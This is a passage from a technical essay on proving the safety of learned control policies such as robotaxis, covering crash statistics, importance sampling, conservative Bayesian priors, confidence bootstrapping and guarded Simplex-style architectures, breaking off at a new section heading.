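The record supports firm claims about injuries but not about deaths, which are much rarer. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them as a separate category. At the RAND rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if there had been none, the upper 95% bound would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly too high to show parity with human drivers.

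The record also includes one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash from September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove away. It is fair to count this crash against the learned policy because the human death rate also includes crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong. An assessor who excludes such crashes from one rate has to exclude them from the other. Counting this death raises the upper bound to 1.75 per 100 million miles.

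The RAND rate may be the wrong benchmark here, because it divides deaths by the miles that all vehicles drive. In an example from Waymo, two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Fleet operators count every crash that involves one of their cars, so the fair comparison is with crash involvements per vehicle. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 fatal involvements in 222 billion miles of human driving, which is 2.2 per 100 million miles, or about six in 271 million.

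The record looks better with six expected fatal crashes, because a fleet that matched human drivers would have one or none only about 2% of the time. A second fatal crash would raise that figure to 6%, above the customary 5% threshold. So whether Waymo can already claim fewer deaths than human drivers depends on one or two events and on how an analyst matches the human benchmark to Waymo's routes. A few more or fewer injury crashes would not change the conclusion about injuries.

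All these totals combine many software versions. Waymo pools them because splitting the data would reduce statistical power. A version in service for four weeks would drive about 16 million miles. Human drivers would have around 60 injury crashes over that distance, enough for a useful comparison, but only about 0.2 deaths at the RAND rate.

### Getting more evidence from each mile

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply to the RAND study, proposes counting crashes instead of deaths, because crashes are more frequent and an assessor would not have to wait as long. Seat belts, airbags and other features stop most crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. By his reading of the RAND figures, about a million miles would be enough to show parity with human drivers, which 100 cars could cover in a year.

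The death rate is the crash rate multiplied by the average number of deaths per crash. Bishop's method measures the first factor and takes the second from data on human drivers. Waymo's record can partly test this kind of substitution. In its human benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 is serious. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. Waymo (2024) reported a similar pattern at 22 million miles, with 48% fewer police-reported crashes but 73% fewer injury crashes. For this fleet, then, judging the policy by its minor crashes would have made it look worse than it was.

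A different policy could err in the other direction. One that brakes early for everything it detects but drives at full speed into the few things it misses might have half as many crashes as human drivers but kill 50% more people, because each crash would be three times as deadly. Crashes can also turn serious in new ways that seat belts and airbags do nothing to prevent. In 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

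Simulation can supply rare events on demand. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the vehicles with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are informative if the reconstructions are accurate, but they cover only situations in which humans failed. A learned policy may have fatal crashes in situations that human drivers find easy, which no collection of human crashes would contain.

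Importance sampling makes deliberate use of such rare situations while still estimating the failure rate in ordinary service. Instead of drawing test episodes in their natural proportions $q(s)$, the tester draws them in other proportions $r(s)$ that favour the hard ones, and corrects for this by weighting each result:

$$p=\sum_s q(s)f(s)=\sum_s r(s)\,\frac{q(s)}{r(s)}\,f(s).$$

Suppose a hazard occurs once in a million episodes and the policy fails in one of every ten such cases. The hazard then contributes $10^{-7}$ to the probability of failure, and a tester who sampled naturally would wait ten million episodes, on average, to see one such failure. A tester who stages the hazard 1,000 times will see about 100 failures. If the policy instead passes all 1,000 trials, the zero-failure bound limits its failure probability in that situation to 0.3%, which limits the hazard's contribution to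 $3\times10^{-9}$.

The reduction in testing depends on knowing $q(s)$. If the hazard actually occurs once in 100,000 episodes, the estimate is ten times too low, however many times the tester repeats the test. A fleet can help because its logs record how often its cars meet each kind of situation. But importance sampling works best for known hazards, because a hazard the tester never thought of has $r(s)=0$ and its failures are left out of the estimate.

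Another method uses information that a count of passes and failures leaves out. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies language models, which answer billions of requests a day after being tested on perhaps a few thousand. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a request that gets a safe answer today might get a dangerous one on another try. The paper measures the probability of the dangerous answer for each test request and examines how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases.

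They found that if $Q(n)$ is the probability exceeded by one request in $n$, then $-\log Q(n)$ falls roughly as a power of $n$. For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from $-6$ to $-4$. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest request in 10,000 has a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 a chance of about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly end without a failure, but its scores could be used to predict trouble at a larger scale.

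Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the trend to the ten highest scores from 100 to 1,000 requests and predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. An assessor would still want a wide margin, because an underestimate creates false confidence and the ten highest scores vary between test sets.

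The method assumes that requests in service come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that the trend continues beyond the data. It also needs a score that rises as failure approaches. For a car, the score could rise as the smallest gap to another road user in each episode shrinks. But a policy may keep well away from everyone it detects and give no sign that it will one day fail to detect someone. Daniels and Tudor's program with the overflowing counter is an extreme case, since none of its successful runs was a near miss.

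## The case for combining test results with prior evidence about the design

The calculations for test programmes and fleets leave out what engineers usually know about a system, such as how simple its design is, what checks it went through and how the same team's earlier products turned out. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 calculations showed that a short test can support a very strong claim only if the assessor already had good reason to believe it. Strigini and several colleagues at City, University of London have since worked out what an assessor can justifiably believe before testing, and how much a failure-free record adds to it.

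Britain's nuclear regulator already asks for both kinds of evidence. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes a safety argument with two "legs". One must show that the developers worked to a high standard, and the other consists of independent checks, including statistical tests.

The licensing of the Sizewell B reactor shows how hard it is to weigh prior evidence about a design without numbers. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that the plant's protection software originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and a review of the whole plant then relaxed the target to one in 1,000. The regulators accepted the software based on how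 its developers had produced and analysed it, and the large statistical test came only after they had licensed the reactor. Nobody had stated how confident the experts were in either figure, or how confident they needed to be.

### The trouble with a convenient prior

A textbook Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, but Bishop and colleagues note that experts find it hard to state even one or two points of one. People become good at judging probabilities when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. But experts in critical software see few products and rarely learn their true failure rates.

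Assessors therefore often choose a standard curve because it looks plausible or simplifies the algebra. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object that such a curve includes assumptions the assessor can't justify. The data outweigh these assumptions if a test produces many failures, but the assumptions can decide the result if it produces few or none.

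Suppose that before the policy passed its 1,000 test episodes, the assessor was 80% confident that it fails in no more than 1 episode in 1,000, and that the client will accept up to 2 in 1,000. For simplicity, we place the 80% at exactly 1 in 1,000. The result then depends on how the assessor spreads the other 20% over higher failure probabilities. If the assessor spreads it evenly all the way up to certain failure, which looks neutral, the clean test leaves a 0.009% chance that the policy misses the client's target. If the assessor places it all just above 2 in 1,000, the chance is 8.4%, about 900 times as high, although the test and the assessor's stated belief are the same.

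The even spread implies that a bad policy fails about half the time, which looks pessimistic. A policy that bad would never have passed 1,000 episodes, so the clean test removes nearly all the doubt. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) warn in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a prior predicting poor reliability before a test can lead to an overoptimistic conclusion after it.

### The least favourable prior

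In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the one or two beliefs that the evidence can justify, rather than choosing a full prior distribution. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion from the actual test results.

The simplest case involves no test at all. Suppose an expert is confident, with probability $1-x$, that a system's probability of failure on demand is at most $y$. In the worst prior that fits this belief, the system fails with probability exactly $y$ if the expert is right, and on every demand if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

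$$(1-x)\,y+x=x+y-xy.$$

Bishop and colleagues devised this formula to examine reasoning they had met in practice, in which an engineer who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below $10^{-5}$ treats it as certain to be below $10^{-3}$. With these numbers the formula gives about $10^{-2}$, nearly all of it from the 1% doubt. This is ten times the bound the engineer took as certain.

It therefore helps to have evidence about how safe the system would be if the main argument were wrong. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop, considers a 90% chance that a system's failure probability is $10^{-7}$ per mission and a 10% chance that it is $10^{-2}$. The overall failure probability is then about $10^{-3}$, ten thousand times the figure in the main claim. He suggests looking for a "backup claim" that would hold even if the main one failed. If the assessor could show that the system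 is no worse than $10^{-4}$ in any case, the overall figure would fall to about $10^{-5}$. Without the $10^{-4}$ bound, 1,000 failure-free missions would still reduce the worst-case overall figure from $10^{-3}$ to about $4\times10^{-5}$.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to road testing. Let $X$ be a vehicle's unknown probability of a fatal crash per mile. The developers have an engineering goal $\epsilon$, and before road testing the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that they have reached it:

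$$P(X\le\epsilon)=\theta.$$

After $n$ miles without a death, the assessor wants to claim that $X$ is no higher than some less demanding bound $p$. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior has only two points. It puts probability $\theta$ at exactly $\epsilon$ and the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $p$. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

$$P(X\le p\mid n\text{ clean miles})=\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

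The worst case places $\theta$ exactly at the goal, because a vehicle better than the goal would be more likely to produce a clean record, and that record would count more in its favour. The hardest bad vehicle to detect is one that barely misses the bound $p$, because clean miles would soon rule out a vehicle far worse than $p$.

### Fewer miles for a confident assessor

Zhao and colleagues use RAND's human death rate of $1.09\times10^{-8}$ per mile as the bound and set a goal a hundred times lower. Solving the formula for the distance that gives confidence $c$ yields

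$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right).$$

An assessor with 90% prior confidence in the goal needs 69 million clean miles to be 95% confident that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor with 10% prior confidence needs 476 million. RAND's calculation, which uses no prior, requires 275 million. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

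| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence in parity |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An example with 1,000 hypothetical fleets shows where the 69 million comes from. Of these, 900 have reached the goal and 100 are slightly worse than human drivers. After each fleet has driven 69 million miles, about 893 of the good fleets and 47 of the bad ones have had no failures. Of those 940 fleets, 95% are good, so the assessor's doubt falls from 10% to 5%.

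The test driving does not check the goal itself. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the death rate is no higher than about one in nine billion miles, and supporting that claim at the 90% level by driving alone would take 21 billion miles without a death. The prior therefore contributes a claim that is much harder to test than the one the assessor wants to make. An assessor whose prior confidence is below about one half gains nothing from the method, because they would need more miles than RAND's calculation requires. The comparison is loose, because RAND's 95% is not a probability that the claim is true.

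No amount of failure-free driving can support a bound below the goal, $\epsilon$. The assessor said only that the death rate is probably no higher than the goal, which is consistent with a prior in which the rate is never lower than the goal. This prior gives a lower rate zero probability before the test, and Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability from zero. A trillion failure-free miles would convince most statisticians that the rate was well below $1.09\times10^{-10}$, but an assessor who used only the original belief could not draw that conclusion.

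Claims just above the goal also require a very large number of miles. With 90% prior confidence, a bound twice as high as the goal takes 6.9 billion failure-free miles, about half of what the rule of three requires. A bound only 10% above the goal takes 69 billion, nearly three times what the rule of three requires. To support a stronger claim, the assessor has to justify another belief, such as some confidence in an even lower rate.

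With 90% prior confidence, a single death raises the distance needed to show parity from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the calculation needs a lower limit on the death rate, because even a perfect driving system can suffer a burst tyre. Zhao and colleagues set this limit at $10^{-15}$ per mile. The worst prior then places the good vehicles at the limit instead of at the goal. Vehicles that safe would almost never have a fatal crash, so one death is strong evidence that the vehicle is not one of them. If the assessor could justify a lower limit of one tenth of the goal, 700 million miles would be enough. The distance required after a death therefore depends heavily on the lower limit, which has no effect when there are no deaths.

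The method is more practical for modest targets. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that inspects offshore rigs, with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a required bound of one in 1,000. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal, about 830 failure-free miles are enough, whereas the rule of three requires 3,000. Both figures assume that outcomes are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a 2022 extension of the method, relaxes that assumption.

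### Confidence that there are no dangerous faults

An assessor may be better able to judge whether a system has any dangerous faults than how often it fails. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that inspections, mathematical proofs and other development methods aim to remove faults. Nobody has a scientific basis for saying that a particular set of these methods produces a failure rate of $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$. But the methods might justify some confidence that a simple product contains no dangerous faults, and software without such faults will not fail dangerously however long it runs.

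The aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 69, 62 and 26 for the next three levels. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) interpret this to mean that meeting more objectives makes an assessor more confident that the software has no faults, but does not lower the failure rate by any known amount.

A confidence of 95% could come from a developer's past products. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a method with an unbroken record gives about that figure after 20 successes in 20 similar projects. But the earlier products may have had faults that long use didn't reveal. The confidence could also come from estimates of how many faults developers make and how many their checks catch. If a project of this kind starts with five dangerous faults on average and checking removes 99% of them, the expected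 number left is 0.05. If faults occur independently, the chance that none remain is $e^{-0.05}$, or 95%. If the checks catch only 95% of the faults, the chance drops to 78%.

Let $P_0$ be the prior confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that in the worst prior all the faulty systems have the same probability of failure $q$. After $n$ clean hours, the probability of surviving another $m$ hours is at least

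$$\min_q\;\frac{P_0+(1-P_0)(1-q)^{n+m}}{P_0+(1-P_0)(1-q)^{n}}.$$

If $q$ is high, the system would probably have failed the test. If $q$ is very low, the system will probably survive the next $m$ hours anyway. The worst case lies in between. For $P_0=0.95$ and $m=n$, it is a fault that causes a failure about every $1.4n$ hours, which gives a faulty system a 49.4% chance of passing the test. The probability of surviving another $n$ hours is then

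$$\frac{0.95+0.05\times0.494^2}{0.95+0.05\times0.494}\approx0.987.$$

The same calculation for longer periods and other priors gives the worst-case probabilities below. The second column uses the flat prior from Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper:

| Further operation after $n$ clean hours | No prior opinion | 50% confident of no faults | 90% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ hours | 0.500 | 0.828 | 0.974 | 0.987 |
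| $10n$ hours | 0.091 | 0.596 | 0.927 | 0.964 |
| $100n$ hours | 0.010 | 0.516 | 0.905 | 0.953 |
| Any length of time | 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.950 |

Most of the confidence in the last column comes from the prior. If an assessor is 95% sure that a system has no dangerous faults, the probability that it will survive any given period is at least 95% before any testing. A failure-free test raises this lower bound to 98.7% for a period as long as the test and to 96.4% for one ten times as long, but adds almost nothing for one a hundred times as long. If the assessor should have been only 50% sure, the probability of surviving another $10n$ hours is only 60% in the worst case, and the assessor could not detect the mistake from the test results.

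The test still matters, because without it the assessor does not know how bad a faulty system would be. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine avionics software with a 90% chance of having no catastrophic faults, but a 1% chance of failure per flight if it does have them. The 90% chance might satisfy the wording of the aviation rule, which says that such failures should not be anticipated in the life of an aircraft type. They think the public would find the 10% chance of having such faults unacceptable. Flights without failures can rule out faults that severe fairly quickly.

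### Bootstrapping

The table suggests a way to put a system into service gradually. Operators can deploy a few units and claim only that these will run safely for a limited time, without first proving that the system will be safe for its whole life. If that period passes without a dangerous failure, they can use it to justify a larger deployment. Bishop and colleagues call this confidence bootstrapping and note that developers of automated vehicles already do something similar intuitively.

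*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a system that must run for about $10^9$ hours over its lifetime without a dangerous failure. Only a few units run in the first year, and together they might accumulate $10^5$ hours. Given 95% confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, a failure-free test of $10^4$ hours, which is feasible, supports the claim for that year. After a year without failures, the record is 110,000 hours, which supports a claim about the next 1.1 million. If the fleet grew this fast every year, its total would pass $10^9$ hours in the fifth year.

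Rushby and colleagues believe that this explains how aircraft certification works. By 2014, Airbus A320-series aircraft had made more than 62 million flights, while a test programme before certification might include about 1,000. An assessor can learn very little from so few flights about the whole life of an aircraft type, but they may be enough to assess the first six months of service with a small fleet. Their explanation is a hypothesis about how certifiers reason, and Rushby and colleagues propose ways to test it. One is to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of the kind of fault those objectives address.

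The early steps are risky. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the worst-case chance of a dangerous failure in the first year is 3.6%. This figure assumes a fault that causes a failure about once in 41,000 hours. A system with such a fault has a 78% chance of passing the 10,000-hour test and, if it passes, a 91% chance of failing dangerously during the year. A system that just met the aviation target of $10^{-9}$ per hour would have a 0.01% chance of failing in $10^5$ hours. The assessor can therefore justify starting service without having shown that the system meets the target, so the first passengers may face more risk than the target allows.

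If each year's operation is ten times as long as the whole record before it, the 3.6% applies again every year. The chance of any dangerous failure over the system's life can't exceed the assessor's initial 5% doubt, so the yearly risks can't simply be added together. If operation grows more slowly, each year's risk is lower.

### Controlling the growth of a fleet

In Bishop and colleagues' method, a decision maker sets an acceptable risk and then calculates the confidence horizon, which is the amount of future operation that the failure-free record supports at that risk. With an acceptable risk of 5% and 92% prior confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, the horizon is five times the past operation. For a fleet of constant size, one year without failures therefore supports five more years of operation.

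When a fleet is growing, a failure-free record supports a shorter horizon, meaning the period of future operation it can justify. If vehicles enter service at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and one failure-free year supports only another $\sqrt{6}-1$, or about 1.45, years. In one example, a manufacturer runs five vehicles in a restricted environment, such as a mine, for two years without a failure. If the fleet stayed at five, this record would support another ten years. If production then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. Producing only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months, so managers can control the risk by controlling production.

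For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues rely on confidence that the accident rate is very low, because they do not expect anyone to have much confidence that such a car has no dangerous faults. If a decision maker is 80% confident that the rate is no more than $10^{-8}$ per kilometre and accepts a 10% risk of an accident at each step, past operation supports three times as much future operation. One test car can run for a month, three cars for the next month and nine for the month after that. Those 13 vehicle-months then support another 39, which the nine cars would complete in 4.3 months.

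This shortcut works only for a short time. At 10,000 kilometres a month per car, an accident rate of $10^{-8}$ adds about one percentage point to the risk over 100 vehicle-months, which is small compared with the accepted 10%. Over longer periods it adds more, and, as with the engineering goal, an assessor who has claimed only that the rate is probably no higher than $10^{-8}$ can't use clean driving to claim a lower one. Bishop and colleagues expect developers to keep collecting other evidence, for example from simulation and further verification, to justify stronger beliefs as the fleet grows.

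### When the prior fails

A single accident caused by the driving system ends this form of bootstrapping, because it proves that the system has a dangerous fault and removes all the confidence that rested on there being none. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when an accident would be alarming. Later it becomes too harsh, because a vehicle with an acceptable accident probability of $10^{-8}$ per mile still has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million miles, which a fleet of Waymo's size drives in less than three weeks.

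After a software update, an assessor can use evidence from the old version only with some justified belief that the new version is at least as safe. The same applies when the system moves to a new place of operation. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a vehicle moves to a setting where adverse scenarios are less common. The assessor has 80% prior confidence that the vehicle meets its engineering goal and 90% confidence that it is no less safe in the new setting. After 200 clean scenarios there, the worst-case confidence that the vehicle meets its required bound is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it to 89.9%, and more of them would add very little, because the prior beliefs limit how high the confidence can go.

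Prior beliefs about a design can be badly wrong even after careful development. Bishop and colleagues recall that the Space Shuttle's early software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. The first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Conservative Bayesian inference spares an assessor from making unjustified assumptions about the detailed shape of a prior, but it doesn't protect against being too confident in the one belief the prior contains.

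In 2019, Zhao and colleagues called justifying a strong enough prior for automated vehicles "an unsolved problem". Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that systems built on machine learning can qualify for such a prior, because traditional assurance depends on an almost complete understanding of how a system works. In their 2020 article, Zhao and colleagues look for the prior in a separate safety subsystem with a simple task, such as stopping the car. Engineers could verify this subsystem by conventional methods.

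## The case for guarding the policy with a simpler, separately assured system

A separate safety subsystem can supply a prior for a statistical calculation, but some engineers would rest the whole safety claim on the subsystem and claim little or nothing for the learned policy. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. They doubt that engineers can understand a trained neural network well enough for traditional assurance, so they look for designs in which safety doesn't depend on the network. Others try to assure the learned part itself, and many designs fall between the two.

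A drone is easy to guard if its only safety requirement is to stay inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the drone is about to cross the boundary, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Neither system has learned components, so engineers can verify both by ordinary methods. Designers can sometimes change a task to make such a guard possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus that shares its route with cars and pedestrians has to recognise them, but on a dedicated track it could operate without sophisticated perception.

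### How a guarded system works

The policy proposes an action several times a second. Each time, the guard uses a simple model of the system to predict where the action could lead and checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe from there. If so, the guard passes the action on. Otherwise, it blocks the action and the fallback takes over.

In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha developed in the 1990s, a failed check switches control to a second, simpler controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this arrangement for vehicles and robots that use large AI models, with a verified safe controller as the fallback. A shield, as the term is used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), replaces a single unsafe action and then lets the policy continue. A safety filter changes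 the action as little as it can. For example, if the policy commands a car to accelerate at 2 m/s² and only 1 m/s² is safe, the car accelerates at 1 m/s². *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that engineers can attach such a filter to any policy without retraining it. Car engineers often call the three parts of a guarded system the doer, the checker and the fallback.

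Aviation has a standard for this approach, ASTM F3269, which describes how to keep an unmanned aircraft within safe bounds when it contains functions too complex to verify. In a report for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide a template for arguing that a guarded system is safe. The template includes separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, along with a set of recovery actions.

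### What engineers have to prove

A state is recoverable if the fallback can start from it and keep the system safe from then on. Engineers have to prove that the fallback works from every state the guard classifies as recoverable, and that the guard intervenes before the system leaves those states. The guard can therefore allow an action only if every state the action could lead to before the next check is also recoverable.

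Safety then follows for any policy, however bad. The system starts in a recoverable state, and every action that passes the check leads to another one. When an action fails the check, the fallback takes over from a state in which it is known to work.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback is to brake to a stop. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow the car at 6 m/s². The distance it needs is

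$$d=vt_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}=15\times0.5+\frac{15^2}{2\times6}=7.5+18.75=26.25\text{ m}.$$

A guard that checks the gap ten times a second has to brake as soon as it measures 27.75 m or less, rather than 26.25 m, because the car covers another 1.5 m between checks. This assumes that the car holds a constant speed until the brakes respond. If the policy could be accelerating the car at 3 m/s² throughout that time, the car would reach 16.8 m/s and the guard would have to act at a gap of 33.1 m.

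The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The guard detects the obstacle and measures the gap and the speed accurately. If its distance measurement can be wrong by 2 m, engineers can add 2 m to the threshold, but no margin helps with an obstacle that the guard misses altogether.
- The brakes work as well as the calculation assumes. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², a car that starts to react at 26.25 m will hit the obstacle at 8.7 m/s (31 km/h).
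- The obstacle stays where it is. The car can't avoid an oncoming vehicle just by stopping.
- The guard finishes every check on time, and the policy can't delay or overrule it.
- The car is safe once it has stopped.

The assumption about timing needs its own evidence. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, distinguish the longest running time measured for a piece of code from the longest possible. Tests may miss the slowest case, so the measured time may be too short. Static analysis instead calculates an upper limit from models of the code and the processor. This is practical for a guard that runs a few essential tasks on a fixed schedule with a minimal operating system.

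*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes how to stop the policy from interfering with the guard by running the learned components in a separate virtual machine that is always treated as untrustworthy. Its designers built guarded controllers this way for a pendulum and a small rover. The work took specialist skills, and running two operating systems on one computer left less capacity for each.

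The guard must also have the right set of recoverable states. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) tested a guard with a learned boundary between safe and unsafe states. Of 288 trials in which a simple system started at high speed, 187 began inside the boundary, and none of those ended in a collision. The other 101 led to 47 collisions, 22 of which braking alone could have prevented. A guarantee therefore does not cover a system that is already outside the boundary when the guard takes over. By the zero-failure bound, the 187 collision-free trials show only that the guard fails in at most 1.6% of such starts, so proving a learned guard safe poses the same problem as proving a learned policy safe.

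### Why a guard changes the arithmetic

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how much a simple backup can add to a safety claim. The work grew out of Sizewell B, where either the primary protection software or a hard-wired backup can shut down the reactor. The software has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, but the backup is simple enough that an assessor might reasonably believe it has no design faults.

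Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex system fails on a randomly chosen demand. Littlewood and Rushby call the simple system perfect if it has no dangerous faults. Let $p_B$ be the probability that it is imperfect. If it is perfect, the two systems together cannot fail. If it is imperfect, they assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex system does. This gives

$$P(\text{both fail})\le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect})=p_A\times p_B.$$

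The multiplication is valid because whether the simple system has a dangerous fault is a fixed property of its design and doesn't depend on how hard a demand is. If the two probabilities are known, the complex system's failure on a particular demand is no evidence about whether the simple one has a fault.

The same calculation works for a learned policy with a guard. By the rule of three, about 3,000 failure-free episodes support an upper bound of $10^{-3}$ on the policy's failure probability. If the assessor is 99% confident that the guard is perfect, the bound for the whole system is $10^{-3}\times10^{-2}=10^{-5}$. Testing alone would need about 300,000 failure-free episodes to support that bound. The policy must be one that would have been safe without help in all 3,000 episodes, so testers have to examine every intervention by the guard and count the necessary ones as failures of the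 policy.

For systems that run continuously, the policy's failure rate replaces $p_A$. If a policy fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and there is a 1% doubt about its guard, the two together fail dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours. According to Littlewood and Rushby, aviation guidelines already allow something similar. A system that needs the highest level of assurance, Level A, can consist of a Level C main channel and a Level A monitor.

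Engineers can't multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary systems in this way, because both tend to fail on the same hard demands. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each system fails on 10% of the hard ones and never on the others. Each then has a failure probability of $10^{-3}$. Multiplying these gives $10^{-6}$, but the true probability that both fail is $0.01\times0.1\times0.1=10^{-4}$, a hundred times higher. In general, if $f_1(s)$ and $f_2(s)$ are the systems' chances of failing in situation $s$, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their overall failure probabilities,

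$$P(\text{both fail})=p_1p_2+\operatorname{Cov}(f_1,f_2).$$

The covariance measures how much the same situations are hard for both systems. Burns and Littlewood consider it about as difficult to estimate as the reliability of the whole system. In experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs did not fail independently, although using several of them still improved reliability on average.

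The figure of $10^{-5}$ for the guarded policy is an average over two different possibilities. The guard has a 99% chance of being perfect, in which case the system never fails in this way, and a 1% chance of having a fault, in which case the system may fail as often as once in 1,000 episodes. If every vehicle in a fleet has the same guard and the fleet runs a million episodes a day, the average is ten failures a day, but the actual number could be zero or a thousand. A fault that severe would show up within hours. One that affected only a few rare situations could stay hidden much longer, though it would also cause fewer accidents.

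Perfection is a strong claim even for a simple guard. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, one that may fail, but so rarely that the risk is negligible. If the assessor is 99% sure that the guard's failure probability is at most $10^{-7}$, the bound on the system's failure probability rises only from $10^{-5}$ to about $1.01\times10^{-5}$.

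### Doubt about the two probabilities

Nobody knows $p_A$ or $p_B$ exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If the policy fails a test, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the task, which would also cast doubt on the guard. Suppose the assessor sees a 10% chance of such a misunderstanding. If it happened, the policy's failure probability is $10^{-2}$ and the chance that the guard is imperfect is 10%. If it did not, both are practically zero. The averages are still $10^{-3}$ and 1%, but the average of their product is $10^{-4}$, ten times the $10^{-5}$ obtained by multiplying the averages.

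Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability $C$ for problems common to both parts, and assuming that the system certainly fails if such a problem exists. The bound becomes

$$C+(1-C)\,P_A\,P_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's average estimates if there is no common problem. They suggest $10^{-5}$ for $C$, which matches a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause failure. With $P_A=10^{-3}$ and $P_B=10^{-2}$, the total is about $2\times10^{-5}$. Improving both estimates to $10^{-4}$ would reduce their product to $10^{-8}$, but the total would stay at about $10^{-5}$. Beyond a certain point, then, more testing of the policy and more verification of the guard hardly improve the claim, and the independence of the two becomes the main issue.

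Another method uses confidence levels instead of estimating $C$. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that the policy's failure probability is below $10^{-3}$, and 90% confident that the guard's probability of being imperfect is below 1%, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-5}$. Without a prior, the 95% in the rule of three is not this kind of confidence.

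The 1% doubt is also a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby think values between 1% and 0.01% are credible for carefully verified software, but they admit that assessors had no experience estimating such probabilities. As with bootstrapping, a single failure invalidates the claim, and the developers would then have to replace the guard.

### Needless interventions and lost performance

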